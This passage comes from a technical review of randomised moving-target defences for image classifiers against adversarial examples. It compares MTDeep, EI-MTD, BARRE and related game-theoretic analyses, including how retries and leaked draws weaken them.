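The 2019 paper uses ensemble adversarial training instead, again on pictures altered with the fast gradient sign method. This training did not protect the networks from DeepFool or projected gradient descent. At α = 1, single networks classified only 0% to 4% of inputs correctly, while MTDeep classified about 55% correctly. The gain of 50.6 points is the largest that Sengupta and colleagues report.

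The same rough calculation suggests that the attacks now fooled the other networks slightly less than 20% of the time, down from 64%. This may be because each network was trained on attacks aimed at the others, which it also faces when the defender draws it but the attacker has targeted another network. But the training used only one attack method, so it doesn't fully explain why attacks made with the other two methods transferred less.

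The large gain also reflects a weak baseline. Training on single-step attacks left every network almost defenceless against attacks with more steps. Qian and colleagues noted in 2020 that training on projected gradient descent had remained effective where many other defences had failed. MTDeep's experiments do not include a single network trained that way as a baseline, which would be much harder to beat.

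### A vote and a copied model

The 2019 MTDeep paper makes one comparison with a deterministic ensemble, a majority vote of the three ordinary digit networks. Under the fast gradient sign attack on the CNN, the vote is sure to be right on only about 14% of pictures. MTDeep's accuracy is 26.8% against the attacks made with this method.

The vote does badly here because an attack rarely leaves two of the three networks correct. If only one network is correct, an even draw picks it a third of the time, but a vote cannot produce a correct majority. If two are correct, the vote always succeeds and the even draw succeeds two times in three. A vote is therefore better when attacks usually fool only one network, and a draw is better when they usually fool two. The vote might well have done better than the draw with the hardened networks, because attacks on them transferred less, but the researchers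 do not report that comparison.

Sengupta and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no copies of the networks. This attacker sends pictures to the service, records the answers and trains a substitute model to imitate them. The substitute learns from the answers of whichever networks the service draws, so it imitates the whole mix. Pictures altered to fool the substitute left MTDeep with 32% accuracy on the digits, 8 points higher than under the best attack by someone with copies of the networks.

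They conclude that the defender can leave this attack out of the game. That is correct for this substitute. The mix already does better against it than against the attacks in the table, so adding it would not change the best probabilities. However, testing one substitute gives little evidence about attackers who train several, or who use their copies of the networks to build an attack on all of them at once.

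### EI-MTD

Qian and colleagues ran each of their six compact networks on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a PC as the controller, and tested them on ImageNet pictures. Their four attack algorithms were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM); projected gradient descent (PGD); MI-FGSM, in which each gradient step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps; and M-DI²-FGSM, which also resizes the picture at random during the attack.

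With no attackers, the solution is to use MobileNetV2-1.0 for everything, with a clean accuracy of 68.93%. For α = 1 they print this mix:

| Network | Sampling probability | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2-1.0 | 12% | 68.93 |
| MobileNetV2-0.75 | 15% | 67.88 |
| ShuffleNetV2-0.5 | 19% | 64.98 |
| ShuffleNetV2-1.0 | 9% | 66.37 |
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 14% | 61.98 |
| SqueezeNet-1.1 | 31% | 63.45 |

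Qian and colleagues compare EI-MTD with single networks but not with an even draw. The next table adds that comparison, with all values calculated from their payoff tables. It gives the accuracy that remains when every input is an attack and the attacker uses the best of the five substitutes.

| Attack algorithm | Best single network | Even draw | Printed mix | Solved mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.1 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
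| Fast gradient sign method | 36.8 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.1 | 42.4 | 39.9 | 45.6 |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 32.8 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 41.1 |

A defender would usually have done better choosing the networks with equal probability than using the published probabilities. The published probabilities did better only against PGD, by about one point, and they gave customers lower accuracy, 65.1% instead of 65.6%.

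But the printed mix does not solve any of the four tables, so it is not a fair test of the game. Against M-DI²-FGSM, for example, the best mix uses SqueezeNet-1.1 for less than 1% of inputs, whereas the printed mix uses it for almost a third. The printed probabilities may come from networks trained with other settings. A mix solved for the right table beats the even draw by 2 to 4 points.

Qian and colleagues report an accuracy of 41.09% for EI-MTD against M-DI²-FGSM, which is exactly the value of the solved game. If they had drawn networks at random for 10,000 pictures, the result would typically have differed from that value by about half a point. The match to two decimal places suggests that they calculated the figure from the table and did not measure it on the devices.

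That result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where the researchers say EI-MTD stops 80% of M-DI²-FGSM attacks. In their own results, 58.91% of the attacks succeed.

#### Accuracy as α varies

Qian and colleagues recomputed the mix for each α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They report that accuracy falls almost linearly as attacks become more common, and that EI-MTD stays about 15% ahead of each individual network at every α. That lead cannot hold at α = 0, where EI-MTD uses one of those networks for every picture.

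The gain at low α is also small. Under the entry rule from the three-model example, the defender should add a second network to MobileNetV2-1.0 only when attacks reach between 9.5% and 13.3% of inputs, depending on the attack algorithm. At α = 0.1, randomising therefore adds at most about a tenth of a point. Against M-DI²-FGSM, the solved mix beats the best single network by about 3 points at α = 0.5 and by 8.3 points at α = 1. No gain in the tables exceeds 10.4 points for any of the four algorithms.

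#### Training mattered more than the draw

The way Qian and colleagues trained the networks affected accuracy much more than the sampling probabilities did. Compared with ordinary training, learning from the robust teacher raised the compact networks' accuracy on altered pictures by about 33 points on average. Increasing the weight of the gradient penalty from 0 to 1 raised EI-MTD's accuracy under PGD from 27.34% to 55.68%. Choosing the best probabilities instead of equal ones raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

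Qian and colleagues report the same figure, 27.34%, for networks trained with no penalty at a temperature of 10 and for networks trained with a small penalty in their experiment on temperature. The match could be chance, but a copying error seems more likely, which casts some doubt on the size of the penalty's effect.

### Later systems

Newer designs change what happens after the draw, or where the models come from. Tahayori, Saad and colleagues (2025) combine a moving target defence with an ensemble in *HybridMTD*, and take a majority vote for the final answer. They reason that when an attack fools some of the models, the others can compensate.

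Whether a majority vote beats a single random draw depends on how often the attack succeeds. Suppose it fools each model 40% of the time and the models fail independently. One randomly drawn model is then wrong 40% of the time, and a vote of three is wrong 35% of the time. If the attack fools each model 60% of the time, the single draw is wrong on 60% of inputs and the vote on 65%. With rates like those in MTDeep's digit experiments, the vote would be wrong more often than the single draw. Voting also requires running all three models on every input.

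*Morphence* (2021) argues that earlier defences share the weakness of deploying a model that never changes. Adversarial training still reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and formal guarantees cover only input changes below a certain size. In 2026, a project at San José State University added a Bayesian Stackelberg scheduler to Morphence and used it with vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Separating the scheduler's benefit from that of the newer models would require comparing the scheduler with choosing uniformly at random from the same models.

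No published system appears to use this game to choose among language models, or among the guard classifiers that screen their inputs and outputs. MTDeep and EI-MTD both use image classifiers.

### Which comparisons are missing

| Experiment | Best single network | Even draw | Deterministic ensemble | Attack on the mix as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep, ImageNet | Yes | Mentioned, with too small a gap | No | No |
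| MTDeep, MNIST | Yes | Yes | A vote, for one attack | Only through a copied model |
| MTDeep, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EI-MTD | Yes | No | No | No |

The even draw is the most important baseline for judging the game itself, because beating a single network only shows that randomising helps. With ordinary training on small images, and in the ImageNet and EI-MTD tables, an even draw scores 4 to 20 points higher than the best single network when every input is an attack. Solving the game adds another 2 to 7 points. An even draw among the hardened digit networks of 2017, however, does worse than the CNN alone. A defender whose models differ a lot in robustness therefore has more reason to solve the game, or at least to leave out the weakest model.

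The same pattern appears outside machine learning. In his dissertation, Sengupta applies a Bayesian Stackelberg game to a system that switches among 17 sets of software patches. Some patches are decoys that trap attackers who try to exploit a flaw and reveal information about them. In simulations, the defender's average score was −5.87 when always using the most profitable set, −1.66 when choosing evenly among the sets, and −1.26 when using the computed mix. Choosing evenly therefore achieved more than 90% of the improvement. The computed mix also had the practical advantage of needing only 11 of the 17 sets.

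A fair comparison with a deterministic ensemble has to account for training, storage and computation. A service that draws one of six networks has to train and store all six, but runs only one for each picture. A vote of the same six needs equal storage and six times the computation. A single network limited to the computation of one of the six would avoid the extra storage, but it may not be possible to make it any larger than they are. No single deterministic system matches the draw on all three measures, so an experiment should include at least a vote of the same networks and a single network of the same size with the best available training. MTDeep partly meets the first requirement with its vote on the digits, but none of these experiments includes such a single network.

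Neither the MTDeep papers nor the EI-MTD paper reports how much retraining the networks from scratch changes the results. Differences of 2 to 4 points between the solved mix and an even draw could depend on which networks the training happened to produce. The researchers also scored each game's solution on the same payoff table they used to compute it. This favours the solved mix because its probabilities, unlike equal ones, fit any chance errors in the measured rates. Computing the mix on one half of the test pictures and scoring it on the other half would remove that advantage.

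## Attackers who choose a perturbation for each input

The payoff tables so far contain a finite list of attacks, and the adversary has to pick one and use it on every picture. In MTDeep's ImageNet game, the adversary adds the same pattern to every picture. In its digit game, the fast gradient sign method computes a different change for each digit, but the adversary must aim all the changes at the same network. A real attacker has no reason to accept this restriction and could target the CNN with one digit and the recurrent network with the next, depending on which attack is more likely to work.

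Let $r_u(z)$ be the probability that the mix misclassifies picture $z$ after attack $u$, and let $Z$ be the number of pictures. Then

$$\max_u \frac{1}{Z}\sum_z r_u(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_z \max_u r_u(z).$$

When the attacker chooses an attack separately for each picture, the fooling rate is at least as high as in the table game, because the attacker can still choose the same attack every time. The accuracy calculated from a payoff table is therefore an upper limit on the defender's accuracy against this attacker.

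How far accuracy falls below the limit depends on information that the table does not contain. Suppose two attacks each always fool the model they were built for, and fool the other model on 40% of pictures. If the defender picks each model with equal probability, the table gives either attack a fooling rate of 70%. If both attacks transfer on the same 40% of pictures, the attacker gains nothing by choosing an attack for each picture. If they transfer on different pictures, the attacker can fool both models on 80% of pictures and one of them on the rest, which raises the fooling rate to 90%.

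A defender can correct part of the problem by saving the results for each test picture instead of only the averages. Let $m_{n,u}(z)$ be 1 if attack $u$ makes model $n$ misclassify picture $z$, and 0 otherwise. The defender then solves

$$\min_{x,\,w}\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_z w_z \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_z \ge \sum_n x_n\, m_{n,u}(z)\;\text{ for every } z \text{ and } u,$$

where the $x_n$ are again probabilities. This is still a linear programme, and the defender can add clean accuracy to the objective as before. (MTDeep does not include this step.) With 10,000 digits and nine attacks, it has about 90,000 constraints.

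But the attacker can also compute changes that are not on the list, including changes designed to fool several models at once. The theory below therefore lets the attacker make any change up to a fixed size, chosen separately for each input. A model's adversarial risk, or risk for short, is the share of inputs on which some allowed change causes an error. When the defender draws a model at random, the risk is the probability of error under the most damaging change for each input, averaged over inputs. Accuracy under attack is 1 minus the risk.

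### Can a mixture beat a single classifier?

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that for any deterministic classifier, there is a random mixture that performs better in the worst case. They study binary classification in which the adversary incurs a penalty that depends on either how many inputs it alters or how far it moves them.

With either penalty, no single classifier and single attack are best responses to each other. The best attack moves only the inputs near the classifier's boundary, onto or just across it. The defender's best response is to change the answers in the strip where the altered inputs land, but then a different attack is best. This is the same cycle as in the two-model game at the start.

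Pinot and colleagues build a better mixture by finding the best attack on a classifier, then adding a second classifier that does best against that attack. The defender draws the original classifier most of the time and the second one occasionally. In their illustration, the attacker can push eight points over the original classifier's boundary. Adversarial training reduces the number to seven. Drawing the original and a second classifier with equal probability reduces the average to 6.5, because two of the old attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time.

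The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It compares each classifier with a mixture built from that classifier, so it does not show that any single mixture beats all deterministic classifiers. It also relies on the penalty, which gives the attacker a reason not to perturb some inputs.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets the attacker randomise too. In its example, the inputs lie on a line. Half are at 0 and belong to category −1. The other half, split equally between −1 and +1, belong to category +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1.

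Model 1 outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and model 2 outputs +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered inputs. Under attack, each model's risk is 1, because the attacker can move the inputs at 0 across that model's boundary and move the inputs at the two ends to 0, where both models output −1.

Choosing each model with probability 1/2 lowers the risk to 3/4. The attacker can still cause an error on every input at the ends, which make up half of all inputs. The other half are at 0, and the attacker has to move each of them either left, which fools only model 1, or right, which fools only model 2, so each produces an error with probability 1/2.

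If the attacker always moved the inputs at 0 to the right, the defender could switch to model 1 and lower the risk to 1/2. The attacker avoids this by moving those inputs left or right with equal probability, and then neither side can gain by changing strategy. Meunier and colleagues prove more generally that, if both sides can randomise, the lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee. The defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to this value, so the equilibria are approximate. As in the table game, the defender does no worse by committing first.

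In this example, though, a classifier that always answers −1 is a better defence than randomising, with a risk of only 1/2. According to *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, every probabilistic classifier for two categories has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust.

We can see why by comparing an even draw between two models with two deterministic rules. One rule answers +1 if at least one model does, and the other answers +1 only if both do. If the attacker can fool both models with one change, both rules fail. If the attacker can fool only one model at a time, exactly one rule fails. The draw's risk is therefore the average of the two rules' risks, so the better rule is at least as good as the draw. In the example, the rules have risks of 1 and 1/2, which average to 3/4. The same holds for errors on clean inputs, so a defender who cares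 about both kinds of error still doesn't need to randomise.

However, both rules have to run both models on every input, while drawing one at random requires running only that one. With two categories, the main reason to draw at random is therefore to save computation.

With more categories, a draw can beat every deterministic rule. Suppose pictures of a cat, a dog and a fox are equally common, and the attacker can alter any two of them into the same in-between picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each of the three in-between pictures one label. If it labels both of the cat's in-between pictures "cat", it protects the cat, but the attacker can use those pictures to disguise the dog and the fox. The classifier can protect at most one animal, so its risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between each in-between picture's two possible labels at even odds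 has a risk of 1/2. An even draw between two suitable models does this, even though the attacker can always fool either model alone.

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) relate the defender's problem in cases like this to set packing, the problem of finding the largest collection of sets that do not overlap. In the animal example, the deterministic defender looks for the largest group of animals it can protect without conflict, and that group contains only one animal. The researchers use this connection to identify three structural conditions on the data. How often real photographs create such conflicts has to be measured separately.

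### Two models: an even draw or no draw

A defender usually has a few trained models and can't choose from all possible classifiers. For two models, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out in 2023 exactly when drawing at random helps. Every input falls into one of five groups, and the attacker's best change gives each group a simple error rate:

| What the attacker can do to the input | Share of inputs | Error rate of the draw |
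|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but not both with one change | $s$ | the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| Fool both models with one change | $b$ | 1 |
| Fool only model 1 | $o_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Fool only model 2 | $o_2$ | $x_2$ |
| Fool neither model | the rest | 0 |

On the inputs in the first row, which we call contested, the attacker can fool either model but has to guess which one the defender will draw. The models' separate risks are $R_1 = s + b + o_1$ and $R_2 = s + b + o_2$.

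Starting from an even draw, suppose the defender moves a small probability $t$ from model 2 to model 1. The attacker now targets model 1 on every contested input, which raises the risk by $st$. On the other inputs, the risk changes by $(R_1 - R_2)t$. The move helps only if model 1's risk is lower than model 2's by more than $s$. The same argument applies in the other direction, so the even draw is the single best choice exactly when

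$$s > |R_1 - R_2|,$$

and its risk is then $(R_1 + R_2 - s)/2$. Otherwise, the defender can do no better than always using the model with the lower risk.

Suppose the risks are 0.50 and 0.55, and 0.20 of the inputs are contested. The contested share is larger than the gap of 0.05, so the defender should draw evenly, which gives a risk of

$$\frac{0.50 + 0.55 - 0.20}{2} = 0.425.$$

Favouring the better model doesn't help. At 60:40, the risk is 0.44. If only 4% of the inputs were contested, an even draw would have a risk of 0.505, and the defender should use model 1 alone.

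#### Adding clean accuracy

Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem covers only attacked inputs, but it is easy to extend. Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the models' error rates on clean inputs. The defender now wants to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)(x_1k_1 + x_2k_2) + \alpha \cdot \text{risk}.$$

The clean term changes at a constant rate as the defender moves probability from one model to the other. It can tilt the graph of the objective, but the only bend is still at the even draw. The best choice is therefore still an even draw or one model alone, and the even draw wins when

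$$\alpha s > \big|(1-\alpha)(k_1-k_2) + \alpha(R_1-R_2)\big|.$$

In the example, suppose model 1 misclassifies 10% of clean inputs and model 2 misclassifies 20%. The defender should use model 1 alone if α is below 0.4 and pick each model with equal probability if α is above 0.4. No value of α makes a 70:30 split better than both of these options.

#### Why the table game gives uneven shares

To compare the two games, let the attacker be able to fool both models with one change on 25% of inputs, only model 1 on 5% and only model 2 on 10%. Another 20% are contested, so the risks are again 0.50 and 0.55. Now suppose the defender summarises this in a payoff table with one attack for each model, and each attack transfers only on the 25%:

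| Fooling rate | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 25 |
| Model 2 | 25 | 55 |

The best mix for this table uses model 1 about 54.5% of the time, and either attack fools it 38.6% of the time. An attacker who chooses a perturbation for each input fools the same mix 43.2% of the time. The even draw has a slightly higher fooling rate in the table, 40%, but a lower one against this attacker, 42.5%.

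In the table game, the attacker switches from one attack to the other on all inputs at once, at a probability that depends on the average fooling rates and can take any value. When the attacker chooses a perturbation for each input, it has to choose between the two models only on the contested inputs. There it targets whichever model the defender uses more, so it always switches at a probability of one half.

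With three models, the defender needs to consider only ten sets of probabilities. The defender can use one model alone, choose evenly between two or among all three, or use one model half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. This last mix can be best if, on some inputs, one change fools the first model and a different change fools both of the others. Taking clean accuracy into account adds no further options, for the same reason as with two models. MTDeep's digit mix, which uses the recurrent network two-thirds of the time and the perceptron 6%, is not one of the ten.

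#### How low the risk can go

Dbouk and Shanbhag also give a lower bound on the risk for any number of models. If $R_1 \le R_2 \le \dots \le R_N$ are the separate risks in increasing order, then every draw has a risk of at least

$$\min_k \frac{R_k}{k}.$$

With risks of 0.50 and 0.55, the bound is 0.275. Adding a third model with a risk of 0.60 lowers it to 0.20. Reaching the bound requires models whose weaknesses overlap as little as their risks allow, so the bound is more useful for ruling out models. For example, a second model with more than twice the risk of the first can never help. They suggest a rule of thumb that each new model's risk should exceed the previous one's by no more than a factor of $1 + 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of models so far.

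A random draw among models can never have a higher risk than the worst of them. Deterministic ensembles that average the models' scores don't have this guarantee. One model that is confidently wrong can outweigh another that is right but unsure, so the average may fail wherever any one of its members does. This doesn't mean averaging is usually worse.

### A gain that disappeared

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network with adversarial training and a second on pictures altered to fool the first. The defender used the first network 80% of the time. When attacked with an adapted version of projected gradient descent, the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On unaltered pictures, the mixture was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for that network.

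In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the method with several networks and datasets. On CIFAR-10, using a small network called ResNet-20, they first found an even larger gain, of about 15 points. They then measured the same mixture with a test designed for random draws, and the gain disappeared:

| Pictures | Single network | Mixture, original test | Mixture, new test |
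|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The mixture was about 1.5 to 8 points less accurate than the single network in every tabulated comparison, including those with four other network designs and a second way of limiting the size of the changes. Among the sampling probabilities tried, always using the first network worked best under the new test.

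The original test failed because it searched for changes that raised the models' average loss. The attacker wants errors, and a higher average loss does not always mean more of them. Suppose two models sort pictures into two categories, and each errs when its loss exceeds about 0.69. One change to a picture gives the models losses of 0.8 and 0.1, so it fools one of them. Another gives both a loss of 0.6 and fools neither. The second change has the higher average loss, 0.6 instead of 0.45, so a test that maximises the average selects it and wrongly counts the picture as safe.

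For simple linear models, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the original test is equivalent to attacking an averaged classifier, which need not be any of the models the defender uses. The effect appeared when they repeated the original test from ten random starting points and kept the highest loss. This should have made the test stronger, but the mixture's measured accuracy rose slightly, in one case from 69.28% to 70.14%. Networks trained to have dissimilar gradients, as in EI-MTD, can look especially strong in this test because their gradients partly cancel when averaged.

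The 2023 theory shows that the original figures, including the reported 61.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, could not have been right. The second network had no defence of its own, and Dbouk and Shanbhag put its risk at 1. The lower bound then implies that choosing randomly between the two networks can't give more than 50% accuracy under attack unless the first network alone already does.

The new result, 40.7%, is also close to what we would expect if the second network gave no protection. The defender used the first network, which resists attack on 45.7% of pictures, about 90% of the time. If every change that fools the first network can also be made to fool the second, the mixture's accuracy under attack is $0.9 \times 45.7 = 41.1\%$.

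#### Low transfer is not enough

Another experiment in the 2022 paper is directly relevant to MTDeep's method. Dbouk and Shanbhag used three publicly available CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with a method called DVERGE to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on pictures altered to fool one of the others, but failed completely on pictures altered to fool itself.

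These numbers would look excellent in a payoff table, where an even draw would have an accuracy of about 58% and a differential immunity score of about 0.87. Under the new test, with changes of the standard size, the even draw was only 14.9% accurate, compared with 43.4% under the test based on average loss. The main text does not state the size of the changes behind the 87% figure, so part of the difference between 58% and 14.9% may come from larger changes. Even so, the result shows that attacks on single models can transfer poorly while other changes fool several models together. The MTDeep and EI-MTD papers measure only how attacks on single models transfer, so the accuracies they report could be much lower against this attacker.

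### Training models for the draw

In 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed BARRE, a method for training models that a defender will choose among at random. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on pictures altered to fool the whole mix, including the new network.

The two-model formula explains this design. The risk of an even draw is $(R_1 + R_2 - s)/2$, so a good second network should be robust itself and also increase the share of contested inputs. Pinot and colleagues trained their second network only on attacks against the first, which left it defenceless against attacks on itself.

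BARRE also recomputes the sampling probabilities during training. With two or three networks, it only has to compare the few candidate sets of probabilities. With more, it repeatedly attacks the current mix and shifts probability away from the networks that fail most often. This approaches the best mix if the attack it uses finds the worst change for each picture, which nobody can guarantee for deep networks.

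These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the test designed for random draws:

| Network | Operations per picture | Single network | Draw among independently trained networks | Draw among BARRE networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 81 million | 42.0 | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 46.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 48.7 | 51.4 | 52.1 |

The defender draws from five networks, or four for ResNet-18. All the networks are adversarially trained, so the baseline is much stronger than those in MTDeep's experiments. BARRE gains 3.4 to 5.4 points over a single network without reducing accuracy on clean images. Most of this gain comes from drawing among several robust networks, since networks that differ only in their random starting weights already provide 2.7 to 3.8 points. On CIFAR-100, BARRE gains 2.8 to 4.1 points over a single network.

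Dbouk and Shanbhag also compare BARRE with MRBoost, which trains a deterministic ensemble and combines the outputs of all its networks. With four networks each, the two methods are almost equally robust on CIFAR-10, differing by at most 0.1 points. MRBoost needs four times as much computation for each picture, but its clean accuracy is 0.6 to 1.5 points higher.

A defender could also use the computation to run one larger network. The single MobileNetV1 uses almost four times as many operations as a draw among five ResNet-20s. It is 1.2 points less accurate under attack but 2.7 points more accurate on clean pictures, so which is better depends on α. For a device with little processing power but enough storage, the draw is a reasonable choice.

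Solving for the probabilities matters less here than in MTDeep, but it can show that the defender should leave a network out. Dbouk and Shanbhag drew at random from five MobileNetV1 networks trained with MRBoost. The best mix used the first four equally and never used the fifth, which raised accuracy under attack from 48.1% with an even draw among all five to 48.9%.

The gains are far from the limit set by the lower bound. If five networks each had the single ResNet-20's risk of 0.58, the bound would be 0.116, but BARRE's risk is about 0.53. Its results with two ResNet-20s suggest why. Drawing between them gives 44.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.0% for one network. If the two networks are equally robust and the defender draws each with equal probability, the formula implies that only about 5% of the pictures are contested. On most of the others, the attacker can either fool both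 networks with one change or fool neither.

### Newer ensembles and guarantees

Some recent work still evaluates ensembles against an attack on a single model. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well on the same task, and argues that an attack on the best model is less effective against models that use different logic. If the models fail independently, and each fails less than half the time, the probability that a majority vote fails falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. But an attacker who knows the ensemble will look for changes that make its models fail together. Such changes can exist even when attacks on single models transfer poorly, as with the DVERGE networks.

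Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, turn one classifier into many small ones, each trained on different features of the data, and use a random subset of them for each input. Their attacker sees only the final answers, and they measure the defence by how many attempts a successful attack needs. They report significant improvements on synthetic data, but these results don't show how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who has copies of all its models.

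A defender with a mathematical guarantee doesn't have to guess which attacks to test. *CEAR* (2026) combines an ensemble with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. The method uses the frequency of that answer to calculate a radius within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change the answer, even one chosen separately for each input. However, the defender has to run the models many times for each input, which loses the computational advantage of drawing a single model. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points out that, beyond linear classifiers, enough smoothing to remove the vulnerable spots also introduces a lot of error.

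## Attackers who watch, retry or know only part of the defence

In these games, an attacker who computes a separate change for each picture has only one attempt per picture and must guess which model the defender will use. In practice, many services let a user submit the same picture again, and the service's behaviour may reveal which model is in use. Other attackers know less than the games assume, or misjudge how likely the defender is to use each model.

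### What the defender can disclose

An attacker could learn three things about a randomised service: which models it holds, how often it uses each one, and which model will answer the next input. MTDeep needs only the third to stay secret, because Sengupta and colleagues solve the game for an adversary who knows the other two. In the digit game with three networks, publishing how often each network is used gives the attacker no advantage, because accuracy is 29.2% under all three attacks.

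The defender couldn't hide the probabilities for long. An attacker with copies of the models can find pictures on which they disagree, submit them and see which model's answer comes back. After 1,000 probes, the attacker would know each model's probability to within about three percentage points.

Disclosing the models themselves is riskier than it appears in the game. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticises MTDeep on this point. If an attacker knows the models and there are only three to six of them, the attacker may be able to construct one image that misleads them all, and keeping the draw secret then gives no protection.

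### When the draw leaks

An attacker who knows in advance which model will answer can use the best attack on that model. The defender's accuracy under attack then falls to

$$\sum_n x_n \min_u a_{n,u}.$$

For the full digit mix, this is 9.7%, against 11.6% for the CNN alone. The sum averages the models' figures when each is attacked individually, so it can never exceed the best model's figure. Randomising therefore adds no security if the attacker always learns which model was drawn.

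Occasional leaks do less harm. If the attacker learns which model was drawn for a random share of inputs, the mix's accuracy falls steadily from 29.2% to 9.7% as that share grows. The mix remains more secure than the CNN alone until the attacker knows roughly 90% of the draws.

An attacker may be able to tell which model answered from the response time, since a large network usually takes longer than a small one. The output may also reveal the model, because models may differ in how confident their scores are or in the errors they typically make. The defender can delay every answer to match the slowest model and return only the category, but this slows responses and removes useful information, and the characteristic errors remain.

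These clues arrive with the answer, so they reveal a draw that has already happened. If the service draws again for every input, using unpredictable random numbers, knowing the last draw doesn't help the attacker guess the next one. But it helps a great deal if the service keeps the same model for a while. The clues also help an attacker who has no copies of the models, because they can sort the answers by model and train a separate substitute for each.

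### Trying again

Suppose an altered input fools some of the models, and the defender uses those models with total probability $p$. If the service makes an independent draw each time, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The published digit mix uses the recurrent network with probability 0.665. An input that fools only this network succeeds 67% of the time on the first try, 89% within two tries and 96% within three.

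With unlimited tries, the attacker succeeds if any model in use fails on the input, however rarely the defender draws that model. The full digit mix uses the perceptron for only 6% of inputs, so an input that fools only the perceptron needs about 17 tries on average. The perceptron attack fools that network on 98.04% of digits, so an attacker who keeps retrying eventually gets at least that share past the mix. The CNN alone fails on 88.37% of digits under its worst attack, no matter how often the attacker tries.

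A few tries are enough to remove the benefit of randomising in this game. The payoff table doesn't show which digits fool which networks, but it does set a minimum for the attacker's success. Repeated tries help least when the networks fail on the same digits as far as possible. In that case, the recurrent attack fools all three networks on 25.35% of digits, the perceptron and the recurrent network on another 36.55%, and only the recurrent network on another 28.45%. This gives the following fooling rates:

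| Submissions of the same altered digit | Full mix, recurrent attack (minimum) | CNN alone, CNN attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8 | 88.4 |
| 2 | 84.4 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Unlimited | 90.4 | 88.4 |

A defender who allows three submissions should therefore use the CNN alone, which is also slightly more accurate for customers.

Retries are less of a problem when the attacker loses a lot by failing. An attacker who gains $G$ from a success and loses $c$ with each failure will keep trying only if $pG > (1-p)c$. For an input that fools only the perceptron, the gain has to be almost 16 times the loss. The number of attempts available also varies, from perhaps one for someone passing forged cheques to perhaps thousands for someone uploading files to an online scanner.

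### The case against randomness

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They tested it with randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, comparing a version that adds fresh noise for each answer with one that always adds the same noise. The simulated attacker submitted unaltered pictures repeatedly and waited for an error. Accuracy fell with fresh noise as the number of tries grew, even when each answer combined 100 noisy copies, but stayed the same with fixed noise.

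Lucas and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent against three randomised defences and their fixed-noise versions. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to two of the defences, as long as the smoothing used at least about five noisy copies. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns were enough to match fresh noise. They conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, and recommend that defenders avoid randomness whenever possible. However, DiffPure's 21-point drop with a single fixed pattern is evidence that some variation can help.

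The recommendation is harder to apply to a draw among models. These three defences add random noise to the input of a single model, so fixing the noise leaves most of the defence in place. Fixing the draw leaves one known model for the attacker to target, which in the digit game lowers accuracy from 29.2% to at most 11.6%. Randomising therefore helps against an attacker with one try but can hurt against one with several. Lucas and colleagues leave open how much an attacker gains from knowing the fixed seed, the starting number that determines the noise.

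#### How to count a success

Evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same defence by counting successes differently. In the first two-model game, each attack works half the time if the defender picks each model with equal probability, so the fooling rate in the payoff table is 50%. If one success in many tries is enough, the rate is 100%. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if it fools the model in most of its runs, and under that rule the rate in this game would be zero.

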